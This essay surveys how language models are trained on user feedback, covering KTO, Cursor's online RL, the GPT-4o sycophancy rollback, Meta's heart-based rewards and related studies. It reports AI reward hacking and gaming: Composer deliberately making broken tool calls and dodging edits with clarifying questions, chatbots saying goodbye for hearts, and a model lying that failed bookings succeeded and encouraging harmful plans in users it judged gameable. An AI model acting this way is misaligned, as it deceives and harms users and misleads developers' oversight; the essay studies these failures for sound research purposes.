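Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. Problems arose when other researchers trained language models to maximise such scores. Gao and colleagues' model, for example, produced one-word steps and emoji. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the scores.

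Developers have since relied heavily on rewards that a program can verify. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three language models whose developers published every stage of training. For two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, training ends with reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. Researchers still use learned step scores, often with labels supplied by software, and SOTOPIA-RL uses a related method that scores single utterances. But no program can check whether advice about a quarrel was good, so developers still have to use somebody's approval as the reward for such answers.

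### Learning from unpaired thumbs

Training on comparisons requires two answers to the same prompt, but users normally see only one, which they rate or ignore. In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues published Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that trains on single ratings. They named it after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

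KTO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, π_ref, and measures how much more likely the model has become to give the rated answer:

r = log(π(answer | prompt) ÷ π_ref(answer | prompt))

The reference point, z, estimates how far the model has moved away from the frozen copy on average. With σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), the loss that training tries to reduce is

λ₊ × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for an answer with a thumbs-up

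λ₋ × (1 − σ(β(z − r))) for an answer with a thumbs-down

The first loss shrinks as the answer becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ let the developer make the rarer kind of label count more. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

Suppose β = 1, both weights are 1, z = 0.2, and an answer has become twice as likely, so r = 0.69. Then σ(0.49) = 0.62. The loss is 0.38 if the user approved of the answer and 0.62 if she didn't.

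The slope of σ determines how much a label changes the model. It is about 0.24 here, but only 0.016 for an answer that has become 50 times less likely, so a thumbs-up for such an answer has about a fifteenth of the effect. This limits the damage from mistaken clicks, but it can also keep the model from learning from a rare user who is right.

Like COACH, KTO changes the policy directly, without a separate approval model. It also assumes that the click was about this answer to this prompt.

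### Accepted and rejected code

That assumption fits code completion unusually well. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor trains the model on these decisions in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, drawing on more than 400 million requests a day.

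In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show it only when p is above 25%. A designer who wanted a threshold of 40% would use 0.6 and −0.4. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated. It also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

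The theory behind the update requires feedback on the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the next batch of data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If usage stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

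The programmer sees one suggestion in one place and reacts within seconds, so there is little doubt about what she is judging. She may still accept code with a bug in it. The system also needs a rule for when she doesn't respond. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the same idea, which counts a suggestion as rejected if nobody presses Tab within 10 seconds. This means a suggestion can be recorded as rejected just because the programmer stopped to answer the phone.

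Larger actions are harder to score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, use people's responses to train Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. In a test with real users, its edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also found two ways to cheat:

- Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts them as bad examples.
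- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because code it hadn't written couldn't lose it any reward. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

If a hard edit has a 30% chance of a reward of 1 and a 70% chance of −1, its average reward is −0.4, so any action with a reward of 0 is better. Tab's designers use a reward of 0 to keep the model from making suggestions when it is unsure, but in Composer it gave the model a way to avoid work.

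Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. This argument is convincing for code that the user will soon run, but less so when the user can't tell good work from bad or enjoys the bad work more.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

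In a first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the details. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update.

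OpenAI's explanation of why the model changed is an inference, which it called an early assessment. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs data likely amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither post reports training the same model again without the new reward, which would test the explanation directly.

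The inference is plausible, because changes that look harmless one at a time could have this effect together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward is 0.3 higher for correcting a user's mistake than for agreeing with it, and that each of three new signals is 0.12 higher for agreeing. Correcting the user still scores 0.18 higher if any one signal is added, but agreeing scores 0.06 higher if all three are.

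OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, to test for sycophancy, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The posts contain no measurements of how well this worked. MONA would not have helped, because it targets reward hacking that takes several steps, and a model can flatter a user in a single answer.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta ran an experiment much closer to the missing test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether people would attach a heart to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts.

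They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
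| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

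Han and colleagues recommend trying several weights, and found no visible reward hacking at 0.1. Their figures are less reassuring, since raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 produced about a third of the extra hearts but more than half of the extra goodbyes. They also suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only for replies that score well on helpfulness.

This is the strongest evidence here that rewarding users' approval changes a model's behaviour, since only the weight differed and the users were real. Han and colleagues found a more cheerful tone but didn't measure whether the chatbot agreed with false claims, so the result doesn't show sycophancy in the sense of endorsing mistakes.

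### Four ways a thumbs-up misses its answer

Nie and colleagues considered rewarding their characters directly for predicted user reactions. In a small study, their predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up agreed well with trained annotators' judgements. They decided against using the predictions as a direct reward because of four biases, each of which is a way of failing to judge one action in one state.

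The first is delay. When a character asks a clarifying question, users often don't rate it and instead give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The question gets no credit for making that answer possible, so the model that predicts thumbs scores long answers higher than clarifying questions. A formula that spreads credit over the last second can't help when the delay is a whole turn of conversation. Composer's reward instead encouraged clarifying questions, because asking one wasn't judged and so was safer than making an edit that would be.

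The second bias is that users tend to rate at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. The farewell gets the thumbs-up, even though the user may be rating the whole conversation. Nie and colleagues connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy.

A third problem is that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varies greatly between uses, for example between romantic role-play and making images. A model can therefore predict ratings well from the kind of conversation alone. It has learned something about the value of the state, V(s), but the developer needs to know how the actions in that state compare.

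The user's earlier mood causes much the same problem. If the user was already pleased two messages ago, the model predicts a good rating for whatever comes next, so the score again depends on the state, in this case the conversation's history.

Nie and colleagues therefore use the predictions only to help rank sampled replies. A language model writes several replies to the same message, reward models score them, and the best reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Ranking replies to the same message removes any bonus that depends only on the conversation, just as Ji and Chen's comparisons removed the effect of a supervisor's temporary generosity.

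This corrects the last two biases as far as they add the same amount to every reply. It doesn't correct the first two, because a friendly farewell can still outrank a useful question. Ranking only limits how far the model can follow those biases, since it chooses among replies that a model already writes.

The twelfth version's failure showed why limits mattered. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep such rates below 65%, and the next three versions improved engagement again. They report no trial comparing ranking with direct reward, so it is unclear how much ranking contributed to the recovery. Engagement is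 also Meta's goal, and users can stay engaged with a character that does them no good.

### Thanks for a failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested whether a user's words reveal more than a click. It used small language models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that worked by day and trained at night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covered 127 runs, all with simulated users, and the longest lasted a year.

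In the first task, the 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped in a simulated online store. Before training it scored about 13 out of 100, mostly because it failed to buy anything. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose to about 55 but then fell to 27 by day 14.

Kongsilp then had a separate small model do the judging by reading the user's reaction, and built three versions of it. The first learned from a single set of labelled reactions, and four of its five runs reached 34 to 59 with users who reacted plainly. The second learned from a larger model's judgements and faced users who were often polite about failure. One user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" but left without the loafers he wanted, and the judge gave this reaction the top score. Three of this version's five runs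 learned from such reactions on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3, and never recovered.

The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups wrongly scored as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the judge that was given the outcome. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model got about two lessons a day, versus 20 with the other judge. By day 60 the four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, a decline Kongsilp could not explain.

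In the second task, the models served customers who wanted to change flights or orders. Customers couldn't see the database, so they sincerely thanked the agent even when it had made a mistake. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Misplaced thanks can't explain the whole drop, because the success rate also fell, from 23% to 13%, in runs that learned only from real successes.

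Across 97 shopping runs, final scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the lessons were failures (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has stopped buying can only supply failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those finished with scores between 0 and 3.

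Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and learning nothing from unclear reactions. The first rule matters for much larger models too, because even a model that can tell politeness from approval can't recover information the user never had.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Kongsilp's customers made honest mistakes, and the agent did nothing to mislead them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model would learn to cause such mistakes. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

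In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip. In other tasks, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully.

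Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users in the therapy task "gameable", meaning that harmful validation could win their approval. The chatbot received a short description of each user. Even when 2% of users were gameable, it learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other users sound advice.

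Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and harmful validation gets a reward of 1 from them and 0 from everyone else, while honest advice gets the reverse. A model that is honest with everyone averages 0.98, one that validates everyone averages 0.02, and one that tells the two groups apart and responds accordingly averages 1.00. The advantage over plain honesty is only 0.02, yet training still produced a model that targets gameable users. An average over all users would barely show the harm, and this model did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

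Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was gone. Before training, they also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four variants worked best in every task. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but talked users out of the trip instead. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

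The simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments. In the task where users asked for advice about a risky choice, the simulation gave them a good experience whenever they took the risk, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiments show what training will do if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users would reward them.

### Does sycophancy come from approval?

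Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before training on human preferences, which researchers have often blamed for it. They tested three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, at each stage of training, measuring how often each model gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image.

Before preference training, the models had learned to imitate example answers, and their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% during the later stage that rewards verifiable answers.

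This is good evidence that preferences are not the sole cause of flattery, but it doesn't rule out thumbs-up ratings as a contributing cause. The three models learned from prepared comparisons, not from the reactions of the people they were talking to. A model that already flatters users also gives them more flattery to reward.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the judgements themselves. These favoured the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. The margin was often largest where agreeing was appropriate.

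The exceptions depended on who was judging. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own prompts. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. People seem more willing to reward agreement with themselves than with someone else, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that agreement isn't rewarded most where correction is needed.

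Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Correcting the model or changing the feedback

Developers can try to correct a sycophantic model when it answers. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that telling a model not to be sycophantic helps moderately and can backfire. Having the model first consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, and they still responded to real evidence. Responding to evidence matters because a user who objects is sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing the user's influence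 without preserving the model's ability to change its mind for good reasons can make the model less reliable.

Another approach keeps the user's words instead of turning them into a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. They train a model to produce an answer given the prompt and the feedback that the answer received. Afterwards, a user can ask for an answer of the kind that would receive some particular feedback. In theory, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

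π_ref(answer | prompt) × P(feedback | prompt, answer)

In Luo and colleagues' first experiments, their method matched or beat strong methods that use numerical rewards. They also expect it to avoid the risk of reward hacking, but the formula gives reason to doubt this. Suppose a model writes an honest answer 90% of the time, which wins praise 30% of the time, and a flattering one 10% of the time, which wins praise 90% of the time. If a user asks for an answer that would earn praise, the products are 0.27 for the honest answer and 0.09 for the flattering one, so the share of flattery rises from 10% to 25%. Asking for an answer that would earn the comment "you caught my mistake" should favour the honest one, provided that some people in the training data wrote such comments.
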